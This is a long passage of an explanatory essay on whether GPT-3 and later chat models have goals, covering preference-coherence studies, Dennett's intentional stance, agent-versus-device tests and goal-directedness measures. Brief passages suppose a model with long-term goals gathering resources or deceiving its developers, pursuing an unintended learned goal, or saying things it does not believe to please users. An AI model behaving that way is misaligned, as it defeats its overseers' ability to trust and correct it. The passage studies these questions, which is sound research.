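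Kosoy meant the divergence to measure a prior's complexity in this way, but it does not always do so. If a prior gives a weight of 0.001 to ζ0 and 0.999 to a world of human writing, the divergence is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however much information the rest of the prior contains. GPT-3's g could then be almost as large as the length of the shortest program that forecasts equally well, possibly billions of bits. A long table of random moves could get a high g in the same way, given a world that rewards exactly those moves, so Kosoy cannot have intended this result. Putting ζ first in the divergence would restore the larger penalty and bring GPT-3's g back towards zero.

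Even with the formula settled, nobody could calculate the answer exactly, because description length is uncomputable. No program can find the shortest description of everything it is given. GPT-3's parameters put an upper limit of roughly 2.8 trillion bits on its description length, if each takes 16 bits. But showing that g is large requires a lower limit on the length of every policy that does as well, and nobody knows how short such a policy could be. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable too. Kosoy's first version of the definition also counted the time and memory needed to train and run a policy, but it still compared the policy with all possible rivals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offered a measure that researchers can calculate, of how far a system appears to be optimizing chosen variables in a causal model.

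### Preferences in later chat models

Researchers have also tested coherence by asking newer language models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented these in pairs to 23 models and made each model choose A or B. They asked each model most questions ten times, tried both orders, and recorded how often it chose each event.

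They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

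The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the traveller's. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that such models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The fitted utilities predicted choices that had not been used in the fitting, so the finding is not trivial in the way Shah described.

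The fit depends on averaging over both orders in which the events can be listed. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A regardless of which event came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it, and the utilities fitted better when they treated it that way. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead treats a model whose choice flips with the order as responding to surface form and expressing no preference. In its tests of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, changing the framing shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

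Later studies reproduced the good fit but raised doubts about what it means. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied stated preferences, and cites work that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

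*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test to the probabilities. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every option, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models in the study violated this rule to a significant degree, so no single ranking with that kind of noise could explain their choices.

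This is compatible with the high accuracy figures. A model that chooses A over C only 60% of the time breaks the rule, but a ranking with A above C still correctly predicts which it chooses more often. Mazeika and colleagues also let the noise differ from one event to another, which permits some of these violations. The stricter test is therefore clearer evidence against a single ranking with uniform noise than against their own model.

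*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports large inconsistencies in six models' numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. The models were estimating what a person would prefer, such as how much they would pay, so the result is mainly about how well models represent people's preferences, and less about any preferences of their own.

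A consistent set of answers also doesn't show whose preferences they are. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, to answer as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same network produced very different utility functions when one line of the prompt changed, much as Dale's aim reversed when he learned about the brakes. In an ordinary conversation with a chat model, the answers would most naturally belong to the Assistant.

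### Why a base model's answers vary

Post-training seems to account for some of the consistency. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models' decisions in everyday dilemmas before and after the prompt named the values at stake. Models with alignment training generally kept the same decision more often, with one exception. Larger models were also usually more consistent.

*Utility Engineering* relied mostly on chat models, and the oldest OpenAI model on its list was GPT-3.5 Turbo. A base model like the original GPT-3 is harder to test because it does not treat a question as a request for its opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained each of three base models on example answers to survey questions. This taught the models to respond with the number of an option, which the researchers needed to score their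 choices.

They trained eleven copies of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority opinions. Among the copies' answers that matched either party, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mixture. The training that made the model's choices measurable could evidently also give it either party's opinions.

To measure a preference in a base model, researchers have to write a text whose continuation would express it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses unfinished sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" and measures the probability the model assigns to each animal. These probabilities predict how someone who had written those words would continue. A different opening suggests a different writer, and a list of options might come from an exam, an opinion poll or a web form, each with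 its own usual answers.

Even small changes in wording can affect which option a model chooses. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that models seemed to favour the first option more strongly when prompts were phrased as commands, while parentheses could shift a model towards the second. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) deals with the problem by averaging a base model's answers over several prompts and both orders of the options.

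Averaging removes some chance effects of wording, but it may not produce a coherent set of preferences. Suppose the prompts evoke three kinds of speaker equally often. One ranks cats above dogs above horses, another ranks dogs above horses above cats, and the third ranks horses above cats above dogs. The model then chooses cats over dogs, dogs over horses, and horses over cats, each two-thirds of the time. Its average preferences are circular, although every speaker it portrays is consistent.

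## Whether goals give the best explanation of the output

A reader can usually guess Dale's next move without knowing anything about language models, by considering what Dale wants, what he knows about the couple and the car, and what a salesman with that aim and knowledge would do. Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and he held that a system has beliefs and desires if the method reliably predicts its behaviour. Applied to goals, his view avoids the problem of the trivial utility function, which fits every system but predicts nothing because nobody can write it down before seeing what the system does.

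### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett compared three strategies for predicting what a system will do. With the physical stance, an observer uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as one might for a rock sliding down a slope. With the design stance, the observer ignores those details and assumes that the system will do what its designers made it to do, as people usually do when they press a key on a computer without thinking about voltages. With the intentional stance, the observer ignores the design as well and treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

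*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats one of Dennett's examples, a chess program. Someone who supposes that the program "wants" to protect its queen can predict its next move in seconds. The prediction may be wrong, but this method is usually more practical than working through the program's code.

Jack Koch, a research fellow whom Ngo mentored, summarized Dennett's position for forum readers in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (August 2021). Dennett thought that even a thermostat has a few very minimal beliefs and desires, and that there is no point between thermostats and people at which real ones suddenly appear. He also imagined Martians who could predict human society from its microscopic physics. They could make their predictions without attributing desires to people, so the value of the intentional stance depends partly on the observer. Dennett denied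 that this makes the stance a matter of taste, because it either predicts well for a given observer or it doesn't. He thought the Martians would be missing a real pattern in human behaviour.

The 2021 review based its explainability test on this idea. Under the test, an explanation in terms of goals can be better than a mechanical one either because it takes less effort or because it is more accurate.

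### AlphaGo and GPT-3

From the description "AlphaGo wants to win", an ordinary player can predict that AlphaGo will avoid terrible moves and probably win, whatever its opponent tries, but not which move it will play next. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this point about AlphaGo's policy network, the part that can choose good moves without searching ahead. The network's goal fits in a short sentence, while a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

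GPT-3 was also a long list of numbers that could be described in a short sentence, "it wants to predict the next token." The review did not apply its test to GPT-3, but this sentence would not improve an observer's forecasts. To forecast the output from it, the observer has to know which token is likely to come next, which takes a knowledge of English and a rough idea of what was in the training data. An observer who knows these things can make the same forecast from the design stance, by assuming that the training worked.

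AlphaGo's developers trained it to win, so the design stance also predicts that it will win, and the contrast with GPT-3 is less sharp than it first looks. But the goal also helps an observer predict AlphaGo's play in particular positions. The observer can work out which moves would help it win and expect one of them, even in a position no one has seen before. Treating accurate forecasting as GPT-3's goal doesn't help in the same way, because working out which forecast would be accurate is the same task as predicting the text.

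A desire to predict would help explain GPT-3's output if it led the model to do something that training on prediction did not already account for, such as steering conversations towards easily predictable text. But janus had seen no evidence of an agent doing this behind GPT-3's characters.

### ELIZA and the habit of seeing goals

People find it natural to assign goals to programs, but this is poor evidence that the goals improve prediction. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA in the 1960s, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's own words into questions. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long the user had been unhappy. Some people confided in it as though it understood them, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it.

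A user who assumes that ELIZA wants to help will expect sympathetic questions and will often be right. Someone who has read the handful of rules in its script will predict its replies more accurately, including in cases where assuming a goal gives the wrong prediction. For example, that person will know that "I am a teapot" is likely to get a question about how long the user has been a teapot.

*AI and World Models* (2026) describes the urge to find a mind in anything that can hold a conversation as a human instinct, and as a source of both the popularity of language models and the trouble people have with them. But ELIZA is only a partial guide to GPT-3, because a short list of rules clearly explains ELIZA's output better than goals do, and nobody had a short list that predicted GPT-3's text.

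### The simplest explanation

Ronny Fernandez proposed a stricter version of the test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez accepted that Shah's twitching robot maximizes some utility function, but argued that a system is goal-directed only if utility maximization is the most efficient way to predict it.

He distinguished two kinds of efficiency. One is saving time or computation. A person could predict a chess program's moves exactly by working through its source code on paper, but would usually do better to think about how to win from its position. The other is compression, which concerns the length of the shortest program that predicts the system. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and pick the action that scores highest on the robot's trivial utility function.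 The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot does not count as goal-directed.

Shah replied that this argument would also apply to laptops. For many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. He had relatives who talked about their laptops that way, but they had no reason to fear that a laptop would take over the world. His objection works against the first kind of efficiency, which varies with what the observer knows. It has less force against compression, because the length of the shortest program for a laptop doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge, and the choice of programming language changes it by at most a fixed number of bits.

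Another commenter pointed out a practical drawback of compression. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, researchers would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with the behaviour of many possible maximizers. If they could do that, they could probably check directly whether the AI would deceive them.

A short program for predicting GPT-3's text might well contain a part that models people as pursuing goals, since that helps to predict Dale. Such a program would use the idea of a maximizer without treating GPT-3 itself as one.

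### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues had already turned the comparison into a calculation. In their setup, an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs calculates the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. Their method has four steps.

1. List the device hypotheses. Each is a rule that takes the inputs and outputs so far and gives probabilities for the next output. In the most general version the list contains every rule that a computer could follow.
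2. List the agent hypotheses. Each consists of a goal, in the form of a utility function, and the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for that goal but sometimes makes a mistake.
3. Give each hypothesis a weight before looking at the behaviour. With a simplicity prior, a rule that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves it. Goals can get weights in the same way.
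4. Compare how well the two lists predict what the system did.

Write M_d for the probability that the devices together gave to the observed outputs, averaged by weight, and M_g for the same figure for the agents. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A complicated rule can match any behaviour, but it has a low weight because it is complicated. A simple goal has a high weight, and it is a good explanation if the system acts as someone with that goal would. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground" does, because that goal does not explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, a rule and a goal are almost equally good explanations, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally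 simple.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses had only four goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted to the kind of square in front of them and their own last move. With six kinds of square and four moves, there are 24 possible situations, and so 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) fixed rules. The experiments used uniform priors over the goals and over the devices' possible response probabilities, rather than a simplicity prior.

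The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
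| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

On the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have led there. Random movement is hard to explain as the behaviour of either an agent or a device, and the method assigned a 92% probability to a device.

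Two of the results depend heavily on which hypotheses the researchers allowed. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, though an observer might say that the wall-following triangle wanted to do that. When the triangle changed direction, the agent score of 30.3 came from a version of the method that lets an agent switch goals partway. With a single fixed goal, the agent score was 92.1, and the device hypothesis would have scored better.

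The switching result is more relevant to GPT-3, whose text can follow a different goal after every prompt. An explanation that allows for such changes can still be better than a mechanical one, as long as each new goal predicts enough text to make up for the added length of describing it.

The general version of the method also has a limit, because its list of every computable rule includes programs that contain a planner. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device, with a description longer by at most the length of the planner. With enough text, an advantage in prediction can outweigh any fixed difference in length, but only if one explanation keeps predicting better than the other. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes slow programs, which weakens this equivalence.

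### A character's goal, counted in bits

An invented example applies the same calculation to GPT-3's text. Suppose an observer has a good statistical description of English stories but no idea what Dale wants, and needs 800 bits to encode the next 200 tokens of the car-lot story. If the observer adds the statement "Dale wants to sell the car", the same tokens take only 780 bits, because offers and reassurances become less surprising. The statement itself takes 15 bits.

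without the goal: 800 bits
with the goal: 780 + 15 = 795 bits

The goal explanation is ahead by 5 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so an observer who initially thought both explanations equally likely should now favour it by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. In this example the goal saves a tenth of a bit per token, so the two explanations are even after 150 tokens. After 50 tokens the goal explanation would still be 10 bits behind.

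If the prompt is instead the start of a shopping list, knowing that someone wants to sell a car does not make "eggs" or "washing-up liquid" any easier to predict. The goal still adds 15 bits and saves none, so the odds against it are about 33,000 to 1. The goal would do even worse in the version of the story with the faulty brakes, because it would lead the observer to expect a sincere pitch.

The result changes with the prompt even though the network stays the same, so the calculation applies to Dale rather than to the network. A goal of the network's own would have to help explain every kind of text, but the observer would need to describe it only once. If describing the goal took 15 bits and it saved a thousandth of a bit per token, the savings would equal the length of the description after 15,000 tokens. So the network could have a goal whose effect is too small to notice in any single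 text, and not seeing an obvious one in a few samples does not rule it out.

The result also depends on which explanation the goal is compared with. An observer in the position of Dennett's Martians, with GPT-3's parameters and enough time to run them, could calculate every forecast exactly, and no statement about Dale's goal would make the calculation more accurate.

### Koch and Shah on new settings

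Koch thought that AI researchers should ask how much sense it makes to treat a particular system as an agent, given the information available to them, instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents". He applied this to a hypothetical future version of GPT, GPT-N, that behaved much like an agent after a suitable prompt. If nobody could explain this behavior by the system's training to continue text or by the workings of its neurons, he wrote, then "GPT-N with that prompting really is an agent."

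The words "with that prompting" attribute agency to the model and prompt together, as does the calculation about Dale. They also mean that GPT-N could stop being an agent for a given observer once that observer had a better explanation. Koch accepted this and considered questions about internal mechanism secondary, though useful for predicting what a system would do in unfamiliar conditions.

Shah replied in the comments that a definition of this kind can't support the argument about AI risk. The argument is that an AI will do something new once it is out in the world, with disastrous results, and the usual explanation is that it has the wrong goal. That explains very little if having a goal means only that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far. None of that behaviour involved human extinction, so predicting it well is no reason to trust the stance when it predicts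 extinction. Shah thought the argument needed something more, such as details of the mechanism, trends in experimental results, or an analysis of what kinds of system training tends to produce.

Koch answered that people taking the intentional stance can require the beliefs and desires they assign to a system to predict its behaviour correctly in new settings, as well as fit its past behaviour. He agreed that any reason to expect correct predictions would have to come from further assumptions about how the system works. In his view, those assumptions add to the stance rather than replace it, because the stance still explains what people mean by "agent" and so clarifies what else the argument has to show.

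By this point the two nearly agreed. Koch kept his account of the word but conceded to Shah that it does not by itself show that an AI is dangerous. For GPT-3, this means that even a very good goal-based explanation of its stories would be little help in predicting what it would do if connected to, say, a bank account, unless someone first showed that the goal applied beyond the stories.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

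*Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds on Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which may be impractical to calculate except in small cases. Researchers begin with a causal model, choose one variable as the system's decision, and choose a utility function that the system might be maximizing. In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

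The next step is to work out how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave. Since real animals make mistakes, the method considers every possible level of success and finds the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids any further assumptions about the mouse. In this example, the resulting policies have the form

P(move) = exp(β × U(move)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over both moves)

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and when β is very high, it almost always goes the right way. The researchers choose the β that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, then subtract the score of a random guess from the score of that prediction.

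For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best value of β is log 2, and the average log probability of its moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A coin toss scores log ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same goal-directedness, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

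The researchers also tried the measure on a program crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the program's moves more random. The score for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the program was still moving optimally. Reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

A system always scores zero for anything it cannot affect. If the choice of utility functions is wide enough, any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score for its own actions, which is Shah's trivial case again. The paper therefore says that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

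Accuracy might seem a better target for GPT-3, because it depends on the original author's text as well as the forecast. The paper does not work through this case, but the formula is easy to apply to a simplified version. Suppose the network must choose a probability for "stayed" from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the true frequency is 0.7, and the network always answers 0.7. No other forecast has as high an expected log score, so the formula gives the network the maximum for nine options, log 9, or about 2.2.

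A printed table of correct forecasts would also score 2.2. The measure compares a goal only with random behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared goals with mechanical rules. A high score for accuracy would therefore show that GPT-3's forecasts were far from random, which nobody disputes, but not whether a goal explains them better than the model's training does.

The paper also acknowledges a version of Shah's problem. The measure reflects behaviour in the situations researchers happen to observe, so a system's score can change if those situations change. The paper suggests that studying a system's internal workings might eventually avoid this problem, though that research was still at an early stage.

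### The stance applied to chat models

The intentional stance is easier to apply to chat models than to GPT-3, because chat models usually answer as one character. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that a person who gave such answers would be assumed to want to cooperate, and asks which beliefs and desires, if any, lie behind a model's replies. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) argues that the stance is the best tool available for these systems. People get useful results from a chat model by treating it as someone who knows things and is trying to answer, whereas assigning intentions to a hammer adds nothing to what they know about hammers.

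Commenters on that post were less convinced. One pointed out that people already say both a person and a thermostat "want" things without expecting the thermostat to make long-term plans. The commenter argued that people would learn a special version of the stance for language models too, and that the ordinary human version would then add less. Another said the stance stops predicting well when models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods.

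Goldstein and Levinstein examine the stance in more detail in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They do not think that acting only through text prevents a model from having beliefs and desires, since much human action now takes place in text. They think models' sensitivity to the wording of prompts is potentially the most serious problem, because it makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one goal by many means.

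They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model might have a stable goal beneath the varied answers, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. The second reply would be a discovery about the model itself, but it needs predictions to support it. After the fact, almost any answer can look like an attempt to please someone, and a goal that fits every answer does not shorten the description of the output.

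Goldstein and Levinstein find stronger evidence in coding agents, though they leave the question open. These agents break a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails, so an observer will naturally describe them as having beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. But the user supplies the goal, the agents Goldstein and Levinstein discuss begin each session with no memory of the last, and several stages of training and instruction shape the behaviour without a clear order of priority.

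In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the belief half of the stance directly. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some were about a probability, such as the chance that a certain player was the werewolf, and others were about a decision or bet that depended on that probability.

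Researchers used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for its supposed degree of belief, then used that number to predict the rest of its answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The strongest models also responded consistently whether the same decision was presented as a bet or as a choice between two kinds of error, while weaker models were often more reluctant to act if the prompt called it a bet.

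Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the beliefs belonged to the model or to a single run. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers from one run helped predict answers from another, but usually less well than answers from the same run did. This gives some support to the idea that each conversation is a separate agent, though these agents share many opinions.

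The prompts specified the goal, and often how bad each kind of mistake would be. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's beliefs predict its decisions when it is given a goal. It does not measure what goals the model has of its own.

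## Adaptation, time horizon and efficiency

Knowing a system's goal should help an observer predict what the system will do in a situation it has never met. Shah illustrated this in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One chooses its move by using the rules to consider every way the game could continue, while the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second plays as before and loses to any competent opponent.

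Based on this difference, Shah suggested that a system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. "Win the game" is such a goal for the first program. The second program's behaviour fits only something like "play the moves in this table", which Shah thought was perhaps too odd and complicated to count as a goal.

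The 2021 review's generalization test is based on the same idea. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found nobody who disputed that goal-directed systems adapt to new circumstances, at least if they are reasonably competent. They also found support in psychology, where researchers have distinguished goal-directed action from habit for more than fifty years. Habits are quick and take little effort, but they are inflexible. In a standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while a rat that was pressing out of habit continues.

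The review also notes that a trained system might learn a different goal from the one its designers intended and pursue it competently in new settings. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a system is safe.

### Examples in the prompt

In 2018 Shah described existing AI systems as particularly bad at handling new situations. GPT-3 looked like an exception, because it could often pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). The review did not address whether this was the kind of adaptation its test requires.

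Given the prompt "2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 7, 4 + 4 =", a system with the goal of doing sums correctly should answer 8. A good predictor should lean towards 9, because whoever wrote the first two sums probably wrote the third the same way. If the first two sums were correct, the predictor should lean towards 8. It adapts to the text in both cases, but the goal of correct arithmetic would explain only the answer 8.

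GPT-3 could also seem to pass Shah's own test in a game of noughts and crosses without itself aiming to win. Suppose a prompt explains the game's reversed rules and then begins a game. If the moves that follow suit the new rules, the players in the text have adapted, much as Dale does when the couple complain about the price. But if the prompt adds that both players are drunk, a good predictor should make them play worse. Winning would therefore not be GPT-3's own aim, because such an aim would have to stay the same across all these prompts.

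Few-shot adaptation still matters. The program that calculates its moves also has to be given the new rules, so GPT-3's dependence on the prompt does not count against it. But an observer can predict that program's moves under either set of rules by assuming it aims to win. The only obvious aim that fits all of GPT-3's prompts is accurate prediction, and knowing that aim doesn't help an observer predict what GPT-3 will write in the same way.

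### How far ahead a system looks

The review's far-sightedness test, which ties goal-directedness to long timescales, comes almost entirely from AI safety. In psychology, and in Dennett's work, someone reaching for a glass of water has a goal even though they achieve it within seconds. Safety researchers care about longer timescales because a system has little reason to gather resources or deceive its developers unless it cares about something that happens later. A system could therefore do badly on this test and still have goals, though less worrying ones.

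GPT-3's training objective seems to point to a very short horizon. The loss at each position depends only on the prediction for the next token. The whole text already exists during training, so a prediction cannot change what comes afterwards. If the network gives a high probability to "left" in a story where the couple stayed, it still has to predict the token that follows "stayed". Training therefore never rewarded a worse prediction now for making later text easier to predict. A chess program's training, by contrast, can reward it for giving up a piece to win the game thirty moves later.

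Predicting one token well can require looking further ahead. In a rhyming poem, the words in the middle of a line depend partly on the rhyme the poet is working towards, so a network that has identified likely rhymes will predict those words better. Training can also shape the network's computation at one token to help it predict later ones, because the later predictions use that computation and training adjusts it to reduce their losses.

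But looking ahead in this way is different from having a long-term goal. Dale may be thinking about the end of the month, and the network may have to anticipate the end of his sentence to predict his next word, but this doesn't mean the network is aiming at anything that will happen after someone reads the story. GPT-3 also kept no memory between prompts and could take in only a limited amount of text, so a longer plan would have had to be repeated in the text or stored in the parameters from the start.

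GPT-3 could still have had a long-term goal. The form of the loss gives no particular reason to expect one, but training would not have penalized a long-term goal that didn't make the model's predictions less accurate.

### Achieving a goal and achieving it efficiently

The review's competence test separates two things that people usually call being good at something:

- Ideal accomplishment is how far a system is able to achieve its goal. For a chess player, it might be the ability to win against a range of opponents.
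- Efficiency is how quickly or directly the system moves towards the goal. For the same player, it might be the number of moves taken to win.

For a task that continues indefinitely, the review makes the same distinction using regret, the difference between what a system gets and what it would have got by making the best choices. Ideal accomplishment concerns the lowest regret the system could achieve, and efficiency concerns its actual regret.

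The test requires only a minimal amount of ideal accomplishment, because no one can tell what goal a system has if it fails at everything. Beyond that minimum, goal-directedness increases with efficiency but not with ability. Shimi had defended the claim about ability in *Focus* (June 2020), subtitled "you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals". A beginner who loses every game of chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. On Dennett's view, they have the same desire but different beliefs about the position.

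The link between having a goal and acting efficiently is intuitive, and even infants seem to rely on it. The psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed that babies who cannot yet talk expect an agent to keep its goal when circumstances change and to reach it efficiently. But the review also mentions the quantilizer, a proposed design that deliberately pursues its goal less efficiently than it could. It ranks the available actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top few per cent. It should often achieve the goal without the extreme side effects of always taking the top-ranked action, and it would be odd to say that it therefore has less of a goal.

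Efficiency is also hard to judge in practice, because an observer who sees a system perform badly has to decide whether it was inefficient or lacked the ability. A later post on LessWrong proposed describing a system's constraints along with its goal, so that an observer would not mistake limited knowledge or poor reasoning for a weaker goal.

With GPT-3 the problem starts earlier, because efficiency has no meaning until someone names the goal. Suppose GPT-3 writes a story in which Dale talks too much and the couple leave. The story may be an excellent forecast of what an overeager salesman would do, even though it fails as an attempt to sell a car. People who tested GPT-3 in 2020 usually assumed that its task was to give a sensible answer.

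### The commonsense tests of August 2020

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made this assumption in some of the best-known early tests of GPT-3. They published the results of 157 short tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had refused to give them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. Most prompts described an everyday situation and stopped where the reader would have to work out what happened next. Marcus and Davis graded GPT-3's continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if clearly unreasonable, and flawed if nearly right or barely possible.

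They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult. They had also tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game handled well, without recording how many. Some of the remaining prompts were near duplicates. The tests show that GPT-3 could fail at commonsense reasoning, but not how often it failed.

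In one prompt, "you" absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. You sniff it but can't smell anything because of a bad cold, and you drink it because you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure and commented that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison.

Another explanation is that the prompt reads like the start of a story about poisoning. A writer who mentions an absentminded mistake and a lost sense of smell is probably preparing the reader for something bad, and few people would write such a story about a harmless drink. In one version, GPT-3 added a moral advising readers to know what they are drinking. The model may have had the information that grape juice is safe and still predicted that this sort of story ends badly. The tests can't show which explanation is right.

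The settings used to generate GPT-3's text also affected the results. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at temperature zero, with no randomness, and once at a temperature of 0.7 with some other adjustments. Given a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 wrote at temperature zero that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which counted as a success. At the other settings, it wrote that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, then moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

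A single sample is therefore weak evidence about what the network could have produced. If the network gives a sensible continuation a probability of 0.4, one sample will miss it 60% of the time, while ten samples will all miss it only about 0.6% of the time. Sampling at temperature zero does not solve the problem, because a sensible answer will never appear if another answer is even slightly more probable.

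### Whether people were asking in the right way

A month before these tests, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had argued on LessWrong that GPT-3 sometimes failed because people had not specified the task properly. Because GPT-3 had learned to imitate human writing, he wrote, people had to find a prompt that, in real human writing, would probably be followed by what they wanted. For example, GPT-3 could do simple addition, but it did so more reliably when the prompt included a few completed sums.

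He called finding the right prompt an alignment problem, as opposed to a capability problem, which concerned how well GPT-3's text matched realistic human writing. Long addition was a capability problem, because GPT-3 could not do it with any prompt he had tried. His example of an alignment problem was asking GPT-3 to design a cheap fusion generator. Cranks write most of the texts that claim to contain such a design, so a more accurate predictor would produce more convincing crank writing. A prompt that imitated a technical manual, with sections on motors and water pumps before the one on fusion, might do better, though he thought it might also lead to science-fiction jargon.

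One commenter worried that "the alignment problem" would come to mean any difference between a current system and an ideal one. Wentworth answered that his definition prevented this, because it excluded any failure that better general prediction would fix. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to a single wrong answer. For the grape juice story, someone would need to know how a much better predictor would have continued the same prompt.

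Brown and colleagues noticed that when GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation and had not just memorized a table of answers. A forum user pointed out that a system would make the same mistake if it had memorized single-digit sums and applied them column by column.

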